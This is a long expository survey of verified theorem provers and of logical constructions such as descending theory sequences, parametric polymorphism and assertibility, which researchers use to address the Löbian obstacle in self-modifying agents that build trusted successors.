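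Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows this logic, and that the Lisp system underneath executes the kernel correctly. The last proof was the hardest because ordinary Lisp systems are far larger than the kernel, so they developed a new one, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of machine code. By combining these proofs, they showed that the kernel, when it runs on Jitawa, will only prove statements that are true under the semantics of Milawa's logic.

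The theorem relies on a mathematical model of part of the x86 instruction set, and a real processor could have a fault that the model leaves out. Another 200 lines of C code, which set aside memory before Jitawa starts, have no proof. A reader must also trust HOL4, which is used here to prove that a weaker system is sound, just as ZFC can be used to prove that PA is sound.

HOL Light is a related prover with a much smaller kernel, about 400 lines of OCaml. In 2006, John Harrison published a verification of a model of this kernel, carried out in HOL Light itself. A consistent HOL cannot prove its own soundness, by Gödel's theorem, so he proved two variants. Ordinary HOL can prove the soundness of a version without the axiom that infinitely many objects exist, and HOL with an extra axiom, that a very large set exists, can prove the soundness of ordinary HOL. Harrison's model did not include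 the rules by which users define new constants and types.

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens later added these rules in *Self-formalisation of higher-order logic*. Fallenstein and Kumar then used this formalisation in designing successors. Its soundness theorem assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists. HOL4 can't prove this assumption unless HOL is inconsistent, so the reader has to accept it on other grounds.

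Candle extends the verification of HOL Light down to machine code, as Jitawa did for Milawa. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a theorem, also proved in HOL4, that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the whole system, including the compiler that runs inside the prover whenever a user enters a command. Candle's developers published an extended account in 2025.

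### Checkers for Rocq and Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are provers in which a proof is a kind of program and the statement it proves is the program's type. The kernel checks a proof by checking that the program has the right type, so its type checker is also its proof checker. Both kernels handle a richer language than Milawa's or HOL Light's.

The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, has used Rocq to verify a type checker for a large part of Rocq. The team assumes that every computation in Rocq's theory finishes, which Rocq cannot prove about itself, and then proves that the checker follows the theory. If the theory were unsound, the checker would follow it and accept false statements. This is another form of relative trust, in which trust in the code depends on trust in the theory on paper that it implements.

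In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro describes a similar project for Lean 4, whose own kernel is written in C++. Lean4Lean is a separate checker written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the C++ kernel. It can also check its own source code, but this is weak evidence that it is correct, because a checker that accepted everything would accept that code too.

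Carneiro has so far proved only parts of the checker correct. The largest gap concerns inductive types, which include the natural numbers and lists. Lean4Lean can check proofs that use them, but its formal account does not yet specify what a valid definition of such a type adds to the theory. An earlier proof on paper showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for each finite n, an axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Carneiro (2025) noted that nobody had formalised this soundness proof, and it does not cover some newer features of Lean 4.

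Lean's history shows why developers do this work. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added faster arithmetic and other features to the kernel, and some soundness bugs got in. Carneiro found one while verifying Lean4Lean, and the developers have since fixed it. Rocq has also had occasional soundness bugs, which Carneiro attributes to the many interacting features in its kernel. Such a bug could let a user prove a false statement even if the theory on paper were sound. Davis and Myreen are less worried. They think careful review and testing will find most of these bugs, and that a prover with a few obscure faults is probably still much more reliable than people at checking very long proofs.

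Carneiro's earlier system, Metamath Zero, goes further in checking itself. The programme notes for his keynote *Lean4Lean* (2026) describe Metamath Zero as a minimal language that can verify the machine code of its own proof checker. Verifying the machine code rules out errors a compiler might introduce. It can't show that the logic is sound, for the same reason that PA can't prove its own consistency.

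### A builder that also has to act

A theorem prover outputs a list of theorems, and people decide what to do with them. But A1 has to decide for itself whether to build A0, and the result depends on what A0 writes to the registers.

Suppose A0 uses a checker with a shorter proof format, and A1 has proved the relative guarantee for it. If A0 writes 2 and 6 after its checker accepts a short proof, A1 can conclude that a longer proof exists in A1's own theory. This gives A1 line 3 of its five-line argument, □(does(a) → G), where □ now refers to A1's own theory. A1 still needs to derive line 4, does(a) → G, from line 3, and Löb's theorem blocks that step as before. The relative guarantee deals with any difference between the two checkers, but the Löbian obstacle arises even when they are identical.

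The designers can supply the missing step themselves because they aren't restricted to proofs in T. If they already believe that everything T proves is true, they can conclude that A0's actions will be safe. They can then give A1 a fixed rule that lets it replace a checker with any other that provably accepts the same sentences. A1 follows the rule without having to prove that doing so achieves G. The designers' trust in T then extends to every checker that A1 or its successors install under the rule, so the risk doesn't grow with repeated replacements.

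Such a rule works in Milawa because the checker is a separate component that only the switch command can replace. A machine that can build other machines has no such boundary, which is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected their own two-rule scheme. To build a second device with its own checker and write instruction, A1 would have to judge whether that device achieves G, so A1 would need line 4 again.

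The rule also prevents the system from accepting new axioms. An agent that starts with PA can install faster and faster checkers, but it can never install one that accepts the general statement that every Goodstein sequence ends.

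## Designs that keep the successor as strong as its builder

A builder whose successor will act needs line 4 of its argument, the step from "A0 can prove that its action achieves G" to "the action achieves G". The ladder of theories allows this step, but only for a finite chain of successors. Several constructions let the chain go on forever, either by keeping ordinary logic and arranging the theories differently, or by changing what an agent has to prove or the logic it uses.

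### A ladder with no bottom

Suppose we number the theories the other way round, so that the first agent uses S₀, its successor uses S₁, and so on without end. The simplest attempt defines each Sₙ as PA plus the sentence "Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". Definitions of this kind pick out exactly one sequence of theories, even though they look circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

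In this case, though, all the theories are inconsistent. PA can prove from the definition that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. We can define U as PA plus the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent", and reason inside U. Some theory Sₓ is consistent. It contains PA and proves that Sₓ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves everything U proves. Since Sₓ doesn't prove a contradiction, neither does U. So U proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that no theory in the sequence is consistent. But S₀ contains PA and has the axiom that S₁ is consistent, so S₀ is inconsistent, and the same goes for every later theory.

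In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit the general form of this result to the logicians Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If PA can prove that every theory in a computable sequence proves the next one consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent. There are computable sequences of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent, but PA can't prove this about the whole sequence at once.

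Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes such a sequence, which came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each Sₙ is PA plus one axiom with a condition attached:

If n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Hardly anyone expects the condition to fail, since that would require ZFC to prove 0 = 1. PA can check the condition for any particular n by calculation. For example, S₁₇ can verify that 17 doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 and conclude that S₁₈ is consistent. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove ZFC consistent, so the argument about U fails at its first step.

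The theories are consistent if ZFC is. Working inside ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code number of a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. PA proves that the condition in Sₙ's axiom is false, so Sₙ proves only what PA proves. Sₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on back to S₀, which is PA with n layers of consistency statements. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if S₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

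If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, S₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ would prove both that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it isn't. Each new axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, the agents would not become dangerous. The chain would stop at the agent whose number codes the proof of a contradiction, since that agent would be using plain PA. Fallenstein also gives a version in which the condition mentions proofs in S₀ instead of ZFC. To accept that version, we need only believe that PA remains consistent however many layers of consistency statements we add.

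### Goals that say "never"

Each Sₙ proves only that the next theory is consistent, and a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. But consistency is enough for line 4 when the goal is that something never happens. One such goal is that the registers never hold anything except their original contents or two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, which is the weaker goal "D or G" from the register example, extended over time.

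Suppose that A1 uses Sₙ and A0 uses Sₙ₊₁, and that A0 proves an action follows this rule when in fact it doesn't. Then at some moment the registers will hold a wrong pair. Sₙ₊₁ could prove this by simulating the machine up to that moment, so it would prove both that the action follows the rule and that it breaks it. A1 has already proved that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so this can't happen, and A1 can build A0. A0 can build its own successor in the same way. The argument works only if a program can simulate the world. Fallenstein gives avoiding the destruction of the world as an example of a suitable goal.

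A0's theory is still slightly weaker than A1's, because Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and Sₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. S₀ proves every theorem of every later theory. Logicians measure the strength of a theory with an ordinal, which for PA is ε₀. The ordinals of S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on never rise and can't fall forever, so by this measure the loss of strength eventually stops. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinals all equal ε₀ but had not had time to check.

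Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) observe in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that the theories mathematicians use are ordered by strength, with no infinite descents, and that all known infinite descents use artificial theories. The theories in this sequence are artificial too. Nobody would find "if 17 does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then S₁₈ is consistent" obvious on its own, and the designers accept it because of the consistency proof for the whole sequence.

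### The procrastination paradox

Many goals require something to happen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed a sequence of theories, W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, that seems to cover these goals too. Each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next. The theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound, and a simple task shows the problem this causes.

The goal is for someone to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. There is one agent at each time step, and agent n uses Wₙ. It searches for a proof that if it leaves the button alone, someone will press it later. If it finds one, it leaves the button to agent n + 1. Otherwise it presses the button. Wₙ can prove the following:

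1. Suppose agent n leaves the button alone. Agent n + 1 then runs the same kind of search.
2. If that search fails, agent n + 1 presses the button.
3. If it succeeds, agent n + 1 leaves the button alone, having proved in Wₙ₊₁ that someone will then press it later.
4. Whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true, so someone will press it later.
5. Either way, someone presses the button after agent n leaves it.

This proof is short, so agent n finds it and doesn't press the button. Agent n + 1 finds the corresponding proof and does the same, as does every agent after it, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and compare the agents to a person who always plans to do a task later.

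Every Wₙ therefore proves the false statement that someone will press the button. It also proves that nobody presses it at step 1, at step 2, and so on for each later step. The theory stays consistent because no finite proof can cover all the steps. It can be true only of a number system with extra objects beyond the ordinary numbers, where the press happens at a time given by one of those objects. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that this always happens when each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound.

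A parable in the LessWrong post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* makes the same point. A mathematician claims to have proved a theorem, but the proof relies on the mathematician's advisor having proved it. The advisor's proof relies on her own advisor's, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have "proved" the theorem in slightly different ways, but every proof relies on someone else's. This can't happen in PA, because the chain of advisors would run out, as the ladder of theories does.

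An agent that uses ZFC can't complete step 4 because it can't prove that ZFC is sound, so its search fails and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. A participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that we can construct agents that press the button, but that these agents lack the trust in their successors that designers wanted.

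The paradox affects goals that an agent can always put off, such as curing a disease at some point. A later agent might still succeed however long the others have waited, so no finite delay counts as failure. A deadline removes the problem. If someone has to press the button by step 100, the first 99 agents may leave it alone, but the agent at step 100 can't prove that anyone will press it in time, so it presses the button. Goals that require something never to happen are also safe, because any violation happens at a particular step.

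Discounting, which gives rewards less weight the later they arrive, has an effect similar to a deadline. The contributor jessicata thought discounting would probably allow a proof that the agents act optimally, but wasn't sure we should want agents to discount. An agent that discounts has to treat some finite lifespan for a wonderful human civilization as almost as good as an unlimited one.

### How much each theory can prove about the next

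Between consistency and the full soundness schema there are intermediate properties. One is 1-consistency, which guarantees that theorems such as "someone presses the button at some step" are true. The property of 2-consistency extends this to sentences such as "from some step on, nobody touches the button". Łełyk and Walsh report where the computable sequences stop:

| Property that each theory has and proves of the next | Example of a goal it newly covers | Is there a computable sequence? |
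|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Nobody ever touches the button | Yes |
| 1-consistency | Someone presses the button at some step | Yes |
| 2-consistency | From some step on, nobody touches the button | No |

The second row covers the goal of pressing the button, but it doesn't contradict the paradox. If an agent using a 1-consistent theory proves that someone will press the button later, then someone will. So at least one agent must fail to find its proof, and that agent presses the button, though perhaps after a very long wait. An agent can fail because its search time is limited. In a 1-consistent sequence, the proofs that the agents need get longer so quickly that no choice of time limits lets every agent finish.

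Łełyk and Walsh also construct sequences for 2-consistency and beyond, but no program can list the theories in them. A chain of builders can't use such a sequence, because each builder has to write down its successor's axioms, so the chain would amount to a program that lists the sequence.

### An unspecified number that falls by one

In Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. In programming, a polymorphic function is one that works for many types of input, and here each proof works for many values of a number. The theory, P, is PA with a new symbol κ that stands for some natural number. No axiom states which number it is. For every formula φ(κ), P has this axiom:

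If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

P is sound whatever ordinary number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true. If κ is 1, the axioms require P's theorems to hold when κ is 0, which we have just shown. If κ is 2, they require the theorems to hold when κ is 1, and so on.

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ". P instead proves "if κ > 0 and φ is provable, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ". For example, when φ is 0 = 1, P proves "if κ > 0, then P is consistent". P can't prove κ > 0, and the designers can't add it as an axiom, because P would then prove its own consistency.

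To use P, an agent needs a new action criterion. Suppose A1 acts at step 10 and A0 will act at step 11. Each agent may take an action only if P proves that the registers will then hold no wrong pair for the next κ steps. A1 must therefore show that building A0 is safe up to step 10 + κ.

| Value of κ | What A1 needs | How A1 gets it |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | Safety at step 10 | By checking the direct effects of building A0 |
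| κ > 0 | Safety up to step 10 + κ | A0 will have proved safety up to step 11 + κ. Replacing κ with κ − 1 gives 10 + κ |

If A0 never acts, the registers keep their original contents, which is also safe. A0 can approve its own successor by the same argument, and the theory never gets weaker. P's theorems are true for every ordinary value of κ, so the registers will be safe for any number of steps.

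The drawback is that the goal must divide into finite stretches, which again limits the design to goals of the form "this never happens". In the button example, A1 could prove only that someone will press the button later if κ > 0. That isn't enough to justify leaving it unpressed, so A1 presses it.

### The theorem of 2014

Fallenstein and Soares set out in general terms what a builder needs. In their model, an agent takes its fallback action unless its suggester proves that something else is at least as good. Suppose the agent's theory is T and it is considering an action that would leave behind a successor of the same kind with the theory T′. Their theorem has three assumptions:

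- T proves that the action installs the successor. More exactly, the action's expected utility is an average over what the successor might observe and how it would respond, with a separate term for the chance that the machine stops working as designed.
- T proves that installing the successor and then always using its fallback would be at least as good as using the agent's present fallback.
- T proves the soundness schema for T′, including formulas with a variable.

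It follows that T proves the action is at least as good as the present fallback, so the agent can take it.

The second assumption is quite strict. Suppose the present fallback and the successor's fallback are both worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but installing the successor has a 1% chance of breaking the machine, which would be worth 0. Installing the successor and then using its fallback is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, which is less than 0.5, so the assumption fails. It fails even if the successor is likely to find actions worth 0.9, because the theorem does not include the value of what the successor's search may find.

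The Löbian obstacle arises at the third assumption. If T and T′ are the same, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action the successor could take is at least as good as its fallback, so the fallback would be the worst policy available. Moving one step down the ordinary ladder satisfies the assumption, but only for a limited number of rewrites. Fallenstein's descending sequence satisfies it for "never" statements, and with discounting, the comparison of expected utilities can be written as one.

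### An implementation in HOL

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in the theorem prover HOL4 in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). For a sentence φ, their tools produce a HOL4 proof of "if φ is provable, then φ", assuming that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. The proof uses the verified soundness theorem for higher-order logic to show that a provable sentence is true inside that universe, then shows that φ means the same inside the universe as outside. HOL can't prove that such a universe exists, so it proves this implication only under that assumption, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

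For a chain of successors, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such universes. They call the method model polymorphism, because an unspecified level of the hierarchy serves as κ. The hierarchy is a much stronger assumption than ordinary software verification requires.

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project asked experts to review this paper while it was considering a grant to MIRI. Soares (2016) reproduces and answers some of their remarks in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. One reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and that they appeared to have no program, written within HOL, that could check the coded proofs such a system would exchange. The reviewer thought the approach might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

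Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but progress was slow because "practical snags" required further development of HOL itself. Soares added that the aim was to test the idea by writing it in code and to encourage the verification community to develop tools for systems that change, not to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

Another reviewer suggested that a finite ladder of theories would be an easier solution. Soares replied that finite ladders help in a sense but miss the underlying problem. MIRI regarded the obstacle as a symptom of how poorly current models of reasoning handle reasoning about themselves, not as a matter of choosing a tall enough ladder for an agent it wanted to run.

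### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, begins with a successor that only proves theorems. Suppose A1 may take some action once it has proved φ, and an assistant reports that φ is provable in A1's own theory. A1 can't conclude φ until it has checked the assistant's proof, even though it knows the check will succeed.

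A designer could add the rule that whenever φ permits an action, □φ permits it too. But the rule doesn't cover the case where A1 proves "φ or □φ" without knowing which is true, even though either one would permit the action. A1 might also prove that φ(n) is provable for every n, when the action requires "for every n, φ(n)". Adding □ in front of that general statement doesn't help, because the statement may not be provable even if each φ(n) is.

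Weaver's solution uses assertible sentences. A sentence φ is assertible, written ■φ, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His system has the axiom φ → ■φ, which he calls capture, but not the reverse, ■φ → φ, which he calls release. Adopting release would mean assuming that all justifications are valid, including any that had used release itself. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, so the system doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not.

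These restrictions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. With release, the system could also argue that L is not assertible, because if it were, it would be true. But if L is not assertible, then L is true, so it would be both true and false. Without release, the argument stops before the contradiction.

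Weaver's main theorem is that the system proves, in a single sentence, that everything it can prove is assertible. In symbols, it proves □φ → ■φ for every φ. This holds because the axioms are assertible and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the conclusion is ■φ, not φ. Weaver gives up the conditional □φ → φ, from which Löb's theorem starts, and keeps the rest of its premises.

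He then adds the rule that whenever φ permits an action, ■φ permits it too. A1 can now act on the assistant's report. It can also act on general statements, because if φ(n) is assertible for every n, the axioms make "for every n, φ(n)" assertible. For example, PA proves that each Goodstein sequence provably ends. An agent that starts from PA can therefore show that "every Goodstein sequence ends" is assertible and act on it, although it can't prove the statement itself.

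The method requires the starting theory to be sound. Weaver gives the example of PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent, but with his additions it proves ■(0 = 1), and an agent that accepted 0 = 1 as assertible could justify any action.

### Accepting one judgement and accepting them all

Weaver points out that his rule lets A1 accept a theorem that an assistant reports, which is a single judgement the assistant has already made. The rule does not let A1 give A0 permission to act, because A1 would then have to affirm in advance every judgement that A0 might make.

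Suppose A1 knows that A0 will take some action a, and that A0 will first prove does(a) → G. By Weaver's theorem, does(a) → G is assertible. By capture, does(a) is assertible too, so G is assertible (■G). A1 has therefore proved "if A1 builds A0, then ■G", but its criterion requires "if A1 builds A0, then G". The rule allows a ■ only in front of the whole sentence, and the axioms don't let A1 move it there.

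A designer could relax the criterion and let agents act after proving that an action leads to ■G. But A0 would then use this criterion too, so A1 could prove only that building A0 leads to ■■G, with another ■ added for each generation.

Weaver deals with this by giving agent i a criterion with κᵢ copies of ■ before G, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. Each agent's criterion has one more ■ than its successor's, which is just enough to approve the successor. As in parametric polymorphism, an unspecified number falls by one each time, but here the descent never ends, so no ordinary numbers can satisfy all the equations. The equations are still consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large number, and he suspects that any solution to the problem as posed will need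 a similar device.

These agents still seem vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose agent 2 will either press the button or leave it unpressed after meeting its own criterion. Agent 1 can then use Weaver's derivation to justify leaving the button to agent 2. Agent 2 can use the same derivation to leave the button to agent 3, and nothing in the derivation forces any agent to press it. Weaver also mentions the safer option of letting the second agent prove theorems but never act. For a program that rewrites itself, this would mean restricting which parts of its code it may change, much as Milawa does.

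### Willard's weaker arithmetic

Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's theorem because they contain less arithmetic than it requires. Their basic operations are subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication. They can express 2 × 6 = 12 as 12 ÷ 6 = 2, but they can't prove that any two numbers have a product.

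This removes support for D2, the derivability condition that a proof of "if φ, then χ" and a proof of φ can be joined into a proof of χ. Writing one proof after another adds their lengths, which roughly multiplies their code numbers. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't show in general that the joined proof exists. Willard can therefore add, without causing a contradiction, an axiom stating that the theory is consistent.

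In a 2001 paper, he described the limits of this approach. A theory that can prove that every two numbers have a sum can verify its own consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, such as those that can't use intermediate lemmas. To verify its consistency for ordinary proofs, the theory must also give up the ability to prove that sums always exist.

A1 would gain little from such a theory. Willard's theories can prove only weaker approximations to their own soundness schema, and A1 needs the full schema for line 4. The lost arithmetic would also cause difficulties, because an agent that can't prove that every number has a square can't prove that a program for squaring numbers always gives an answer.

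### Logics of knowledge without introspection

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach considers logics of knowledge and belief. Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has the axiom Kφ → φ, because nobody can know something false. It also implies positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, which means that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. Positive introspection corresponds to D3.

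S5 also has counterparts of D1 and D2. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, the proof of Löb's theorem works with K in place of □. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom for every φ, the agent "knows" every sentence, including false ones. Ahrenbach finds similar failures in several other widely used logics of knowledge and belief.

Ahrenbach's remedy is to give up positive introspection. One of his two logics instead requires that if an agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. The agent can then regard each of its beliefs as possible knowledge without being sure that it is. The other logic requires only that if an agent believes φ, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow in either logic.

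A builder that works by formal proof can't adopt this remedy. PA proves □φ → □□φ because a program can check proofs, and designers can't drop this principle without also dropping the arithmetic that describes the checking.

The logics themselves also lead to a contradiction, which follows from an argument Richard Montague published in 1963. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knows λ, then λ is true, so the agent doesn't know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know λ, which is λ itself, so λ is a theorem. By the counterpart of D1, the agent knows every theorem, so it knows λ, which contradicts what we just proved.

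This argument does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach keeps both Kφ → φ and the counterpart of D1, and he insists that realistic agents can form self-referential sentences. His logics are consistent as long as they contain no sentence like λ, and his proofs about them use models in which no such sentence can exist. Besides avoiding Löb's theorem, the kind of agent he has in mind would therefore have to give up either the general principle that whatever it knows is true or the assumption that it knows every theorem of its own logic.

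## Proving expected utility instead of a yes-or-no goal

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an action either achieves the goal or it doesn't. A builder that maximizes expected utility has to compare averages over possible outcomes. On 22 October 2004, in a reply to Wei Dai about the Gödel machine's axioms, Yudkowsky explained why this might need new mathematics.

An expected utility depends on chains of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of B given A, then of C given A and B, and so on. With 20 events that can each go two ways, there are 1,048,576 chains. To avoid evaluating them one at a time, the builder needs theorems that cover them all together. Yudkowsky could imagine some theorems of this kind, and gave the example of alpha-beta search, which chess programs use to skip lines of play that can't affect their choice of move. Mathematicians can prove, without mentioning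 probabilities, that it gives exactly the same result as a full search.

A shortcut that works only some of the time is harder to justify. Suppose a chess program looks only at the five most promising replies to each move. It runs ten times as fast as a full search and picks the same move in 95% of positions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad its moves are in the other 5%, how often such positions come up, and what the program does with the time it saves. A proof would have to derive the shortcut's average value from axioms about probability and the environment. Yudkowsky thought this was a new class of problem, and so was proving the expected utility of a program that rewrites game-playing programs. He expected Gödel's theorems to cause trouble in the second case. He had read nothing on either problem and suspected nobody had considered them.

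### A guaranteed minimum

Part of the problem is easier than it looks, because the sentence "this action has an expected utility of at least 10" is either true or false. Suppose A1 is deciding whether to build A0, which will choose a watering schedule for a farm. Utility is the harvest in tonnes. The year will be dry with probability 0.6 and wet with probability 0.4. Without watering, the farm produces 8 tonnes in a dry year and 13 in a wet one, so not watering has an expected utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.

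A0 looks for proofs of sentences of the form "schedule a has an expected utility of at least r". It keeps a list of the bounds it has proved, which starts with 10 for doing nothing. When its time runs out, it takes the schedule with the highest bound. Suppose the search ends like this:

| Schedule | Highest proved lower bound | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Water every morning | 14 | 14 |
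| Water when the soil is dry | 12 | 17 |

A0 waters every morning. It has maximized what it can prove, which here is not the same as maximizing expected utility.

When A1 decides whether to build A0, it knows only the first row. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of schedule a, and let □ refer to A0's theory as before. A1 would like to reason as follows:

| Line | Statement | A1's grounds |
|---|---|---|
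| 1 | A0 takes some schedule a with a proved bound r, so □(EU(a) ≥ r) | A0's code |
| 2 | r ≥ 10 | The list starts with 10, and A0 takes the highest bound |
| 3 | □(EU(a) ≥ 10) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | EU(a) ≥ 10 | Line 3, if whatever A0 can prove is true |
| 5 | EU(build A0) ≥ 10 | Line 4, if building A0 costs nothing |

A1 doesn't know which schedule A0 will choose, but it can still conclude that the farm can expect at least 10 tonnes. The argument follows Arbital's rule that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, here "some schedule". Line 4 uses the soundness schema, as in the register example. Because of Löb's theorem, A1 can't justify that line if both agents use the same theory, but it can if A0's theory is one rung lower on the ladder.

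With expected utility, though, the two agents must share the same utilities and the same probabilities, because EU has to mean the same thing in A0's proofs as in A1's. If A0's axioms put the chance of a dry year at 0.9, its theorems would be about a different average from A1's, and line 4 would not give A1 a bound on its own average.

A1's proof also can't count the gains from A0's search. The farm will actually get 14 tonnes, but A1 can prove only 10. If building A0 used up 1 tonne, A1 could guarantee only 9 and would have to refuse to build it, even though the farm would really get 13. To do better, A1 would need to prove something about how well the search will probably turn out, which is the problem Yudkowsky thought was new.

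### An agent whose code is part of the world

A1 treats A0 as an ordinary part of the world that its actions can affect. Most formal models of agents rule this out by placing the agent's computation outside the environment and connecting the two only through actions and observations. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that maximizes expected reward, has this form, and its definition assumes that future versions of the agent will choose well.

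Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the boundary. In their model, the environment runs the agent's program and can also overwrite it. Their formula defines the best program to start with:

π* = the π₁ of at most l bits for which V(π₁) is highest

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], where the sum runs over all possible πₜ.

π₁ is the string of bits the programmers write into a block of memory, and πₜ is what the memory contains at step t. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into πₜ. The utility u rates the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weight γₜ keeps the total finite. V adds up the utility of every possible future, weighted by its probability. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations because whatever the program observes or does is already part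 of how the environment changes.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a pattern in a small square. Its utility is 1 while a certain part of the pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose the weights for the steps after the start are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an undefended heart survives each step with probability 0.9, V is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the pattern can dodge most gliders, so that its heart survives each step with probability 0.99, V is about 0.98. The best pattern may have to learn a lot about gliders, but it need not contain any description of its utility function, because V depends only on what happens after the program starts.

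In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said some people thought this framework was too general and lost the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He answered them that an AI able to copy itself and spread over many computers and robots would be hard to identify as a single agent anyway.

The formula gives no practical way to find the best program, since a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates. Which program is best also depends on ρ. Orseau and Ring note that once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do at least as well as all others in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1.

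Fallenstein and Soares argue that a self-improving agent faces the same choice as Orseau and Ring's programmers when it decides what its next version should be. In their suggester-verifier design, the agent looks for an action that is provably at least as good as the fallback, rather than for the best program. They simplify the problem so that the agent makes one observation and then takes one action, which includes both what it does to the outside world and what its own memory contains afterwards. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but it only needs to prove statements about EU and may never calculate its value.

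When the action is to build A0, the expected utility breaks down like this:

EU(build A0) = P(∗) × EU∗ + Σ P(o) × EU(o, A0(o))

The sum runs over the observations o that A0 might make, and A0(o) is what A0 does after observing o. P(∗) is the probability that the machine stops working as designed, and EU∗ is the expected utility in that case. On the farm, suppose that P(∗) is 0 and that a reliable forecast tells A0, before it chooses, whether the year will be dry. A0 does nothing unless it has proved that a schedule is at least as good for the year it expects. With the soundness schema, A1 can conclude that the harvest will be worth at least 8 in a dry year and at least 13 in a wet one, so the average is at least 10. A1 needs the schema only to get the bound for each observation, and averaging the bounds is arithmetic.

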